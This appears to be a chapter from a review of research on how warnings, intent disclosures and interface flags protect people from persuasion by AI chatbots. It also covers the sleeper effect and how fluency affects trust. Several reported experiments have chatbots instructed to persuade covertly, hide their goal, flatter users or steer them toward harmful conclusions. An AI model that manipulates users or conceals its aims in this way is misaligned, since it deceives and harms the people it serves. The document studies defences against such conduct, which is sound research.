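An intent disclosure is a notice that someone has, or may have, instructed the AI to persuade people. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not learn this from feedback alone. Three papers from 2026 tested such notices, which cut the AI's influence by about half or more in all three. None of the identity labels or sycophancy banners described so far clearly had an effect that large.

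### Recognising a sales pitch

The idea behind these notices comes from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about sellers' goals and tactics, and how they use this knowledge to cope with advertising and sales talk. Suppose a shop assistant tells Andy that a coat suits him. If he takes this as her honest opinion, it is some evidence about the coat. If he then notices that she works on commission and says the same to everyone who tries one on, the remark is evidence only of how she sells coats. Andy now treats the remark as a tactic, a shift that Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning.

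According to Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, persuasion knowledge covers both the tactics and the goals behind them. People can have this knowledge without using it. In *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, people's judgments of a brand depended partly on whether they mainly wanted to avoid losses or make gains. The difference disappeared when the manipulative intent was obvious or when nothing hinted at it. When the researchers made people suspicious beforehand, those focused on gains reacted much like the more cautious people focused on avoiding losses. A warning may therefore help most when the signs of persuasion are ambiguous and the listener isn't already looking for them.

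Recognising a persuasion tactic can make people more sceptical of a message, but they can also find the message more credible if they consider the tactic fair.

### Forewarning before chatbots

Psychologists have tested warnings about human persuaders since the early 1960s. In a typical experiment, they told some students that a message would argue against their view, for example by calling for compulsory final exams at their university. All the students then received the message and reported their attitudes. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled 17 comparisons of this kind. Warned people agreed with the message 0.38 standard deviations less than unwarned people did. The size of the difference depended heavily on whether people were willing and able to think about the topic.

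| Comparisons | Effect of the warning on agreement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Topic affected participants personally (6 experiments) | −0.92 |
| Topic affected them less (the same 6 experiments) | −0.01 |
| Participants wrote down their thoughts before the message (3 experiments) | −0.64 |
| A task distracted them before the message (3 experiments) | +0.20, not significant |

Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning works by getting people to prepare by rehearsing their own reasons and looking for flaws in the other side's. If something keeps people from doing this, the warning has no detectable effect. The content of the warning mattered much less. Warnings about only the intent to persuade reduced agreement by 0.45 standard deviations, and warnings about only the topic and position reduced it by 0.42.

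Warnings had the opposite effect on people who had not yet received the message, moving them towards its position by 0.37 standard deviations across 20 studies. The shift was larger when people expected an expert speaker, and it largely disappeared if the researchers then cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-image, since somebody who agrees in advance can't feel gullible for being persuaded later. This makes any experiment on warnings harder to interpret, because people's stated attitudes may partly reflect how they want to see themselves.

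### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a disclosure that a chatbot intends to persuade with a label identifying it as an AI, testing both in live conversations. They recruited 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Each person rated a policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers drew the 60 policies from an earlier study, mostly choosing ones on which chatbots had been especially persuasive. They instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-5.6, to lead with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

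A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, and then saw a banner throughout the chat. The rest saw a longer card with the same badge. That card said the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

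| Notice | Average move towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) | Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 98% | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 99% | 7.5% |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points | 99% | 15.5% |

The AI label made almost no difference. After adjusting for people's starting views, its estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Almost everyone recognised the AI without the label, so it gave them no new information. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

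Adding the instructions reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants who saw them reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also found it more manipulative and felt colder towards it, but they were not detectably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. These results fit Wood and Quinn's explanation that warned people resist by thinking of objections. But participants reported their counterarguing after giving their final attitudes, so it may have been a result of staying unconvinced rather than the cause.

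The estimated effect had the same direction for all 60 policies, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average. More convincing evidence comes from a simpler check, in which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr divided the policies into those on which they expected more persuasion and those on which they expected less. The disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by 7.6 points in one half and 6.2 in the other.

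The disclosure probably did more than reveal an intention people hadn't suspected. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and even participants who saw no notice leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot had tried to persuade them (about 4.6 out of 7). The disclosed instructions raised this only to about 5.2. They may have worked by reminding people of the intention before the chat, or by revealing that the chatbot had been told to hide it. Since the card combined the goal, the method and the concealment, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

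Some participants may also have been persuaded but unwilling to admit it because they had just read that a chatbot would try to change their opinion.

### A general warning that AI can persuade

Nobody can show users a campaign chatbot's instructions unless the campaign reveals them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that doesn't need this cooperation. It told people that language models can sound confident but aren't always accurate or balanced, that somebody can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. It did not say whether anyone had prompted the model they were using to persuade or manipulate them.

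In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some people in the second experiment also learned which answer the model would push them towards.

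| Warning | Change in the AI's effect (out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, first experiment | −1.81 points | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| General warning, second experiment | −3.23 points | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| General warning plus the AI's direction, second experiment | −3.50 points | −6.93 to −0.06 |

In the second experiment, the general warning's effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Also telling people which way the AI would argue had no detectable further effect (p = 0.86), as we would expect from older research on forewarning, though the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a modest benefit. Most people can work out which way a chatbot is arguing within a message or two anyway.

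Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). This percentage is less certain than the interval suggests. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points, and people without a warning moved 8.42 points on average, which implies a reduction of only about a quarter. The two results differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic or style of argument, then averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The figure of a quarter is no more reliable, because the estimate of 8.42 points has an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

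The true reduction may be larger than the measured one, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, whatever happens in between. Since the model usually argued against people's initial views, this drift would look like persuasion in every group, and no warning could remove it. For example, if 2 of the 8.42 points were drift, a warning that removed all the real persuasion would reduce the measured effect by only about three-quarters.

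In the first experiment, one of the five answers averaged into the attitude score was a decision about which of two charities should receive $100. The other four were attitudes, so the combined result doesn't show whether the warning changed the decision.

### Flagging tactics during the conversation

Both of these warnings came before the conversation, leaving users to spot the persuasion themselves. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface, DISARM, that points it out as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice says the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in that reply. From then on, a tag appears under each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Users can open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary keeps count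 across the whole conversation.

In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, it nudged people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful conclusion, compared with 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Confidence in their final belief rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the tags didn't simply leave people unsure of everything.

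About 40% of messages from people who saw the tags showed no resistance. These people disputed what the chatbot had said in 28% of their messages, but challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further towards its conclusion, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.28) and may arise only because easily persuaded people object less.

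Part of the 78% may come from a change in the chatbot's behavior. It was instructed to back off when a participant resisted, so if the tags provoked more resistance, it would have pushed users with DISARM less hard. The experiment also tested the tags, explanations and summary only together, so its results don't show which of them helped.

The greater obstacle to using DISARM is that it was given the tactics in advance. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, and the interface read the tags from that plan. A real manipulator would not share such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more than expected by chance. The result shows how much accurate flags could help, but nobody can yet produce them for an uncooperative chatbot.

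### Trust and influence under different warnings

The experiments on the sycophancy banners and on Orchinik and Rand's warning asked about trust in different things, so their results are hard to compare directly. The banners lowered trust in the chatbot without clearly reducing its influence, while the warning reduced the model's influence without a significant fall in trust in generative AI. The table gives changes in standard deviations, except for the general warning, where they are in points out of 100.

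| Notice | What people rated | Change in rating | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy banner | This chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.08, not significant |
| Chatbot's instructions | Warmth towards this chatbot | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| General warning about persuasion | Generative AI overall | −0.83 points, not significant | −2.06 points |
| DISARM | This chatbot's intentions | −0.84 | −0.50 |

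When researchers asked about the particular chatbot, intent disclosures lowered people's opinion of it too. This makes sense, because someone who learns that a campaign has given one chatbot a secret goal has reason to distrust that chatbot but little new reason to distrust others. Warmth also differs somewhat from trust, since people can dislike a speaker and still think her reliable.

Orchinik and Rand's warning was about language models in general, so we might expect it to lower trust in all of them, and it may have. The confidence interval for the change in trust runs from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69, so trust could have fallen by as much as the warning's effect on attitudes. This is weak evidence that people resisted the model's arguments while trusting AI as much as before. Participants in the DISARM experiment trusted AI assistants less in general afterwards, but so did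 those who never saw the interface, and the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation before asking about trust.

The difference in influence is better supported, though it is not as wide as it looks, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The interval for the chatbot's instructions runs from a reduction of 0.16 standard deviations to 0.34, and the interval for the plain sycophancy banner extends to a reduction of 0.19.

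The tasks also differed, which could explain much of the gap. The older research on forewarning covers messages that contradict what people think. Warned people defend their existing opinion, which protects them when a message attacks it. A sycophantic chatbot instead supports that opinion. If Andy has quarrelled with a friend and a chatbot tells him he was right, defending his view means agreeing with the chatbot. A warning about flattery has to make him argue against his own view, and even a clear disclosure that the chatbot was instructed to flatter him might not do that.

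This can't explain why warnings failed to protect people from biased writing suggestions, because those suggestions often opposed their views. Perhaps people were too busy writing their own text to prepare objections, like the distracted participants in Wood and Quinn's review, but this is a guess.

A warning about a chatbot's motive may also be easier to act on than one about its faults. If Andy is told that a chatbot makes mistakes, he has to find out which of its sentences are wrong. But if he is told that it is trying to persuade him to support a policy, he can expect every sentence to favor that policy and ask himself what the chatbot is leaving out. Orchinik and Rand's warning offers some indirect support for this, because it mentioned persuasion as well as honest mistakes and inaccuracy. Banners and lessons about faults alone have had mixed results, so the part about persuasion may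 account for most of the warning's effect. Testing this would require comparing a fault warning with an intent disclosure in the same conversation, which none of these experiments did.

### Limits of disclosing intent

Participants who were shown the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points towards its position. Only 79% could recall this disclosure afterwards. Assuming it had no effect on the rest, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who took it in. The shift was 13.1 points with the AI label alone, so about a third of the chatbot's influence would remain even among those people. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a distrusted speaker can still offer good reasons.

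Participants in all these experiments saw the warning in only one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice, as often happens with computer security warnings. The experiments measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether the protection lasts.

A detailed disclosure also depends on the deployer's honesty. Participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, while the AI label had no such effect. So a campaign that had told its chatbot to hide its purpose would have good reason to describe that purpose vaguely or not at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and auditable.

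A general warning avoids this problem, since a browser or a school could show it without asking the company behind the chatbot. But it would also appear above honest chatbots. If one conversation in twenty is with a chatbot that somebody has instructed to persuade, and the warning halves every chatbot's influence, users would be better protected in that conversation but would take in half as much from the other nineteen. Nobody has shown that the warning would reduce the influence of honest chatbots, but Orchinik and Rand tested it only on models that were trying to persuade.

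None of these experiments shows that intent disclosures help people tell true claims from false ones. In the British experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had language models check 12,681 of the chatbot's factual claims against the web, and the models rated 95.7% of them accurate. The disclosure must therefore have reduced the influence of many true claims. That can be reasonable, because true evidence deserves less weight when an advocate has selected it, but the experiment can't show whether participants discounted weak or false claims more than the rest. Wood and Quinn's review gives little reason to assume that they did, since the effect of a warning did not vary detectably with the strength of the arguments. DISARM marks individual replies, so it could help people be more selective, but its experiment couldn't test this because the researchers measured only one belief per person, and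 the chatbot always pushed that belief in a harmful direction.

An AI that is trying to persuade people can also be right. Boissin and colleagues used a model to argue against conspiracy theories. If an honest warning that it was trying to persuade had halved its effect, more participants would have kept their unfounded beliefs.

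## How claims outlast doubts about their source

A warning that halves a chatbot's influence at the end of a conversation may protect people less a month later. For example, a homeowner might ask a chatbot about heat pumps in March and replace his boiler in May. By then he may remember what the chatbot told him but not why he doubted it.

Whether this misleads him depends on how he stored the answer. By the earlier calculation, an unsupported claim from a distrusted chatbot should raise his belief from 0.3 to 0.39. If he settles on 0.39 right away, he can safely forget the source, because he has already allowed for its doubtful reliability. But he may instead remember both the claim and his doubt about the source, and decide how much to believe the claim only when the boiler fails. If he has forgotten the doubt by then, he may treat the claim as if it came from an average source. With r at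 0.5 instead of 0.2, his belief would rise to 0.56.

### The sleeper effect

In the sleeper effect, people who hear a persuasive message along with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source, agree with the message more some weeks later than they did at first. Carl Hovland and his colleagues coined the term after they showed a propaganda film to American soldiers in the Second World War. Nine weeks after the screening, the opinions of soldiers who had seen the film differed more from those of soldiers who hadn't than they had after five days.

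Hovland first thought that people forgot who had spoken. But in later experiments people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, so he and Walter Weiss proposed that people remember both the argument and its source but stop connecting the two. Thinking about the topic then brings back the argument without its source.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled 72 data sets in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. The first and second measurements were just over two weeks apart on average, and the table shows how agreement changed between them.

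| What people received | Change in agreement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Message from a credible source | −0.21 |
| Message with a reason to discount it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08, not significant |
| Message that mattered to them, with the reason given before it | −0.06, not significant |
| Message that mattered to them, with the reason given after it | +0.26 |

On average, people who had a reason to discount the message moved no closer to it over time than people who had never received it. The influence of credible sources faded over the same period, so credibility made less difference. Persuasion clearly increased after a delay, by about 0.25 standard deviations, only when people received the reason for doubt after the message and had been willing and able to think about the arguments.

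That combination makes sense if people remember arguments they have thought through better than a brief notice at the end. In the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the reason for doubt, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people did. Disclaimers saying the message was false also produced a larger increase (0.22) than untrustworthy sources did (0.02). However, every disclaimer came after its message, so timing may explain part of that difference.

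The older research predicts little or no sleeper effect when people have a reason to doubt a chatbot before they read its claims, such as when they already know it is an AI or see a banner before typing anything. It predicts a larger effect when someone discusses a quarrel with a chatbot at length and only afterwards reads that it flatters everyone, especially if they thought hard about what it said.

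### Familiar claims from known liars

Doubt can also wear off because a claim has become familiar. In *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) had participants study statements from sources they knew to be truthful or untruthful, then rate how true these statements and some new ones were. Participants who remembered the source could accept the truthful statements and reject the others, but those who didn't had to go by familiarity, which tends to make statements seem true.

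Let R be the probability that a person recollects the source, and F the probability that a statement seems true on familiarity alone. If the two are independent, then

P(accepts a truthful source's statement) = R + (1 − R)F

P(accepts a liar's statement) = (1 − R)F

For example, suppose F is 0.7 and people accept half of all statements they have never heard before. When R is 0.4, they accept 42% of the liar's statements, so they are rightly more sceptical of these than of new ones. If R drops to 0.1, they accept 63%, which is more than if they had never heard the liar.

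In the experiments, participants rated statements from untruthful sources as truer than new statements, unless the sources were especially memorable. When Begg and colleagues made it harder for people to control their use of memory, recollection influenced the ratings less, while familiarity influenced them as much as before. A chatbot may be a hard source to keep track of, since its good and bad answers appear in the same window and in much the same style. If Andy remembers only that "the AI" said something, he can't tell whether it came from the conversation he had reason to distrust.

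### Using a claim while remembering the warning

Forgetting can't explain every failure, because people also use information they have just been told to disregard. Misinformation often keeps affecting people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction also gave another cause, which suggests that people keep using a discredited claim partly because they have nothing to replace it with.

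In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) looked for the same effect with deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The video in the first two showed a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitting that he took a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed that she had been seen eating a burger.

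Before watching, some participants read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Afterwards they rated whether the person had done it, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The second experiment also included a real recording of an actor reading the same script, and a general warning that deepfakes exist. Its average guilt ratings were:

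| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

People who saw a version with the confession drowned out by slot-machine noise averaged −0.29. Compared with that group, viewers given the specific warning still showed about 37% of the deepfake's effect. In the first experiment, warned viewers averaged 0.87 and those who couldn't hear the confession averaged −0.40. Clark and Lewandowsky report in *Supplementary Information for Seeing is Believing* that the warned viewers in that experiment also thought Carter less suitable for public office. The third experiment had no such comparison group, but warned viewers still averaged 1.04.

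The general warning reduced guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, but it did not make people rate the deepfake as more likely to be fake. So a warning can change people's conclusions without changing what they say about the source, the reverse of what seemed to happen with the sycophancy banners. The general warning also reduced the effect of the real confession, so it worked at least partly by making people more sceptical in general. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, too few to detect a small difference between the two warnings.

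Some continued influence would be reasonable in viewers who weren't sure the warning was right. If a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the video is real, takes a real confession as proof, and would otherwise put the probability of guilt at 30%, he should now put it at 44%. Doubt about the warning can't be the full explanation, though, because Clark and Lewandowsky found the same result among participants who said they believed it.

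The researchers are less sure that they can rule out an effect of how they framed the task. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter except that he appeared in a video about taking a bribe, and may have answered according to how they expected the story to go. They also couldn't conclude that he was innocent just because the video was fake.

A later experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger warning and gave people more information. In it, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. Some of these viewers had first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". Warned viewers thought the politician less likely to be guilty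 than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who saw no video did. The word "likely" still allowed for the possibility that the witness was telling the truth.

The percentages for deepfake videos don't carry over to chatbots, because watching a video differs from talking with a chatbot in ways that could matter. Viewers see and hear a person speaking, and they don't take part in the exchange. A deepfake warning also gives them a better reason to disregard the content, since an invented confession is no evidence, whereas a chatbot that makes mistakes or flatters people may still say much that is true. But people can probably believe a warning about a chatbot and still use what it says, as listeners did with the unreliable speaker in the experiment by Pantazi and colleagues. It would be surprising if a warning milder than the deepfake one made people disregard a chatbot completely.

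### Forgetting which ideas came from an AI

People can apply their doubts about AI to a claim only if they remember that it came from an AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this memory in 184 adults. Each participant produced 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said whether the AI had helped with the idea and with the sentence.

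| Who produced the idea and the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone for both | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, participant's sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant's idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI for both | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had explained an AI's idea in their own words usually thought the idea had been theirs, so they identified its source less accurately than they would have by guessing (50%). They were nearly as confident about the source of these ideas (80 out of 100) as about the source of ideas they had produced and explained alone (85).

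Participants probably inferred the source of an idea partly from how the sentence was written. The test showed them only the sentence, and 58% mentioned using features of the writing, such as tone, grammar or length, to identify the source. A sentence in their own style would suggest that the idea was also theirs. This inference gives the right answer for work done entirely alone, so the 92.4% overstates how much they remembered. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people recognised 86% of the items they had worked on but remembered the idea's source for only 39% of those.

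Memory of the content therefore outlasted memory of its source, as the sleeper effect requires. But the participants had no reason to distrust the chatbot, and its ideas were suggestions rather than claims that could be false, so the experiment doesn't show that forgetting the source changed anyone's beliefs. It does suggest that users are most at risk when they rewrite a chatbot's argument for an email or explain it to a friend, because they are doing much the same as the participants who later claimed the AI's ideas as their own. This may also partly explain why warnings failed to protect people from biased writing suggestions, although the researchers in that case measured attitudes soon after the writing.

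### How long a chatbot's influence lasts

Forgetting that a claim came from a chatbot matters only if the chatbot's influence lasts until then, and sometimes it does. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that the measured effect of a chatbot's arguments against conspiracy theories had not shrunk after two months. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of a chatbot's effect on political attitudes remained after one month.

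Other effects fade faster. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Viewers' negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week anyway.

These results don't show whether a warning wears off before the chatbot's influence does, and neither do the experiments on intent disclosures, which ended with the conversation. To test this, researchers would have to follow up several weeks later with people who were warned, people who weren't, and people who never talked to the chatbot.

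They would also have to compare the groups with each other rather than look for a rise in the warned group. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, attitudes shifted by 13.1 points with the AI label alone and 6.3 with the disclosure. Suppose 40% of the influence survives for a month. If the disclosure keeps working, the shifts will be about 5.2 and 2.5 points. If people forget the disclosure but remember the arguments as well as the other group does, both shifts will be about 5.2. The warned group's shift will then have fallen from 6.3 points to 5.2, even though the disclosure no longer reduces the AI's influence.

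Such a test would need about six times as many participants to detect the disclosure's effect equally reliably, because the gap between the groups would shrink from 6.8 points to 2.7 even if the disclosure kept all of its relative effect. Researchers could learn more by reminding half of the warned group about the disclosure just before the second measurement. If the reminder reduced their agreement with the chatbot, they had probably stopped connecting the claims with their source. If it made no difference, they had either allowed for the source already or couldn't undo its influence.

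### When to show a warning

The evidence favours warning people before a conversation. In the data Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, a reason for doubt worked better at first if it came after the message. When it did, and people were able and motivated to think, the message initially moved them by only 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 in the other conditions. But the message's effect later grew by about 0.25, which more than cancelled this advantage. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of experiments.

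An early warning probably lasts better because people can use it while they are forming an opinion. If Andy is warned first, he can settle on 0.39 straight away or think of objections as he reads, and he doesn't have to remember the warning in May. An early warning doesn't always work, though. The deepfake warnings also came first, and viewers still used the confession.

Repeating the warning when people act on the information might help too. Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded some participants of the untrustworthy source just before measuring their agreement a second time. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations between the two measurements in this group and rose by 0.11 among participants who weren't reminded. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is only suggestive. A chatbot could show the warning again when somebody reopens an old answer or copies it into a document, as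 well as at the top of every new chat.

When a claim turns out to be false, people also need a specific correction. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read a misleading AI-generated text. A warning that AI systems can make errors did not, on its own, reduce the text's effect on their reasoning. But it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the effect. A general warning may therefore be worth showing even when it has no visible effect alone, provided somebody later finds the error and tells the people who read it.

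## Fluency, confidence and warmth as signs of reliability

People who have forgotten a warning, or never saw one, can still judge a speaker by their manner. If a heating engineer explains heat pumps clearly, sounds confident and asks about a homeowner's windows, the homeowner will probably think she is reliable, and will probably be right. A chatbot can do all of this whether or not its answer is correct. People encounter this manner afresh in every answer, which may help explain why those who distrust AI in general still accept particular answers from it.

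### What manner reveals about people

Some ways of talking are hard for people to fake. Explaining a technical subject smoothly takes effort and usually knowledge, so someone who has never thought about heat pumps will struggle to explain them smoothly. When the engineer asks about Andy's windows, she uses time she could spend on another customer, which is some evidence that she wants to help him, or at least wants his business.

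Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that confident speakers commit themselves to a message and accept damage to their reputation if it turns out to be unreliable. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and an unsure one, and were more likely to follow the confident one. After learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unsure adviser more than the confident one. Confident advisers also lost more trust over bad advice than advisers whom people had followed for their competence.

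This penalty makes confidence informative. Suppose an adviser gains 1 point each time a customer believes her and loses 10 each time somebody catches her in a confident mistake, which happens with half of her confident mistakes. Sounding confident then benefits her only when she is more than 80% likely to be right, so a customer who understands these incentives can infer from her confidence that she is. If she lost nothing for mistakes, she would gain by sounding confident whatever she knew, and the customer could infer nothing from it.

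Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2018), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, propose that the penalty for overconfidence depends partly on whether people express their confidence in words or nonverbally. Chatbots often seem confident because they don't hesitate, rather than because they write "I'm certain", so users who catch a mistake may have no specific claim of certainty to hold against them.

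### Signals that cost an AI nothing

Maynard calls a chatbot's fluency, helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest "honest non-signals". They are honest because the system does write fluently and has no commission to earn. But he thinks they don't indicate what they would in a person, because a language model can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one and can address the details of Andy's house with very little computation. It also doesn't naturally show where its knowledge ends, as a doctor does by referring a patient to a cardiologist.

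People already discount some signals that take little effort to produce, such as a shop's claim to be the best in town. Maynard thinks people fail to discount chatbots' answers because the answers look as if they took effort, fit the user's own question and come without an obvious motive.

According to Kubsch, readers who can't judge a claim themselves judge its source instead. A chatbot gives them hardly any source to judge, so they imagine a speaker from its vocabulary, fluency and apparent confidence. The speaker they imagine depends on their idea of an expert. Someone who believes that science is technical and settled may read a paragraph of jargon and imagine an expert he has no standing to question. Someone whose community has been harmed by scientists may read the same paragraph and imagine a speaker to be wary of. Kubsch regards both reactions as failures if the reader stops there,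 since neither reader has examined the claim.

If he is right, people can distrust AI in general and still believe a chatbot because they trust the expert they have imagined. Maynard would say they believe it because nothing in the answer makes them suspicious.

Both accounts are theoretical. Researchers could test Maynard's by finding out whether:

- people find fluent AI text more credible regardless of its accuracy, and by more than they do for equally fluent human text;
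- adding hedges and other signs of hesitation reduces this advantage;
- people judge an AI's reliability more accurately when it states the limits of its competence;
- sophisticated users are more vulnerable than others, because they use AI more, feel sure they would notice a problem, and are good at justifying what they already believe. (Maynard calls this last idea a speculation.)

They could test Kubsch's by finding out whether:

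- well-calibrated readers who meet a doubtful claim they can't assess look it up, ask somebody or leave the question open, while others accept or reject it according to how the speaker sounds;
- a reader's vigilance predicts who catches a confident error, even among people who think equally hard about the answer. An engaged but trusting reader might only learn the error more thoroughly.

The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, described in an earlier section, is relevant to Maynard's account. If people knew to discount an AI's fluency, participants should have found the policy message less convincing when they thought an AI had written it, but they were not detectably less convinced. However, they may have been responding to the evidence in the message, in which case its fluency hardly mattered.

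Mercier, who co-wrote the work on confidence and commitment, would probably reply that people learn to discount signals that take little effort to produce. Anyone who has watched a chatbot write a sonnet in a few seconds knows that it can write well without effort. Maynard partly accepts this. He notes that people learned to doubt advertising over the twentieth century, and he expects less of a problem where users know the subject well, compare the AI with other sources or repeatedly see its errors. Kubsch answers that Mercier's confidence in listeners is based on human speakers, who face consequences over time for being confidently wrong. Chatbots face no such consequences, and developers train them to produce what readers like.

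Mercier's reply seems plausible as a prediction about trust, but it gives less reason to hope that users will get better at telling true answers from false ones. A chatbot's true and false answers are about equally fluent, so a user who learns to ignore fluency will believe all of them a little less. To tell which are true, the user needs a sign that differs between true and false answers.

### Fluent and familiar claims

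As the last section described, familiar statements tend to seem true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A leading explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The table shows how the effect varied with what happened when people first saw the statements.

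| First encounter with the statements | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People only read or heard them | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task with them | 0.42 |
| People judged whether they were true | 0.10 |
| No general warning | 0.44 |
| General warning that some might be false | 0.34 |
| No sign of whether a particular statement was true | 0.43 |
| Sign that a particular statement was false | −0.18 |

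A general warning made no significant difference, but this comparison was between studies that also differed in other ways. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* tested such warnings directly in three experiments. The effect of repetition was more than twice as large when people were not warned before first encountering the statements, and the warning still made a difference three to six days later. Ye and colleagues suggest that a warning may add little when people are already judging whether each statement is true.

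Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, gave participants a more specific warning, telling them about the illusory truth effect and asking them to prevent it. In the first experiment, this made no significant difference. In the second, they added questions and reminders to make sure participants had understood, and the warning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. People can apparently correct for familiarity to some extent if they understand what they are correcting for.

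Judging a statement's truth straight away looks more effective than a general warning, though Ye and colleagues note that the benefit seems to disappear after about two days. Signs that a particular statement is false can help even more. People who had such signs later rated the statement as less true than statements they had never seen. In an exploratory analysis, signs that the source was unreliable also greatly reduced the effect of repetition. This result is more encouraging than the experiments by Begg and colleagues, in which familiar statements from known liars often seemed truer than new ones. But the analysis is based on only 16 effect sizes, and chatbot users rarely have a signal as clear as "everything this speaker tells you is false".

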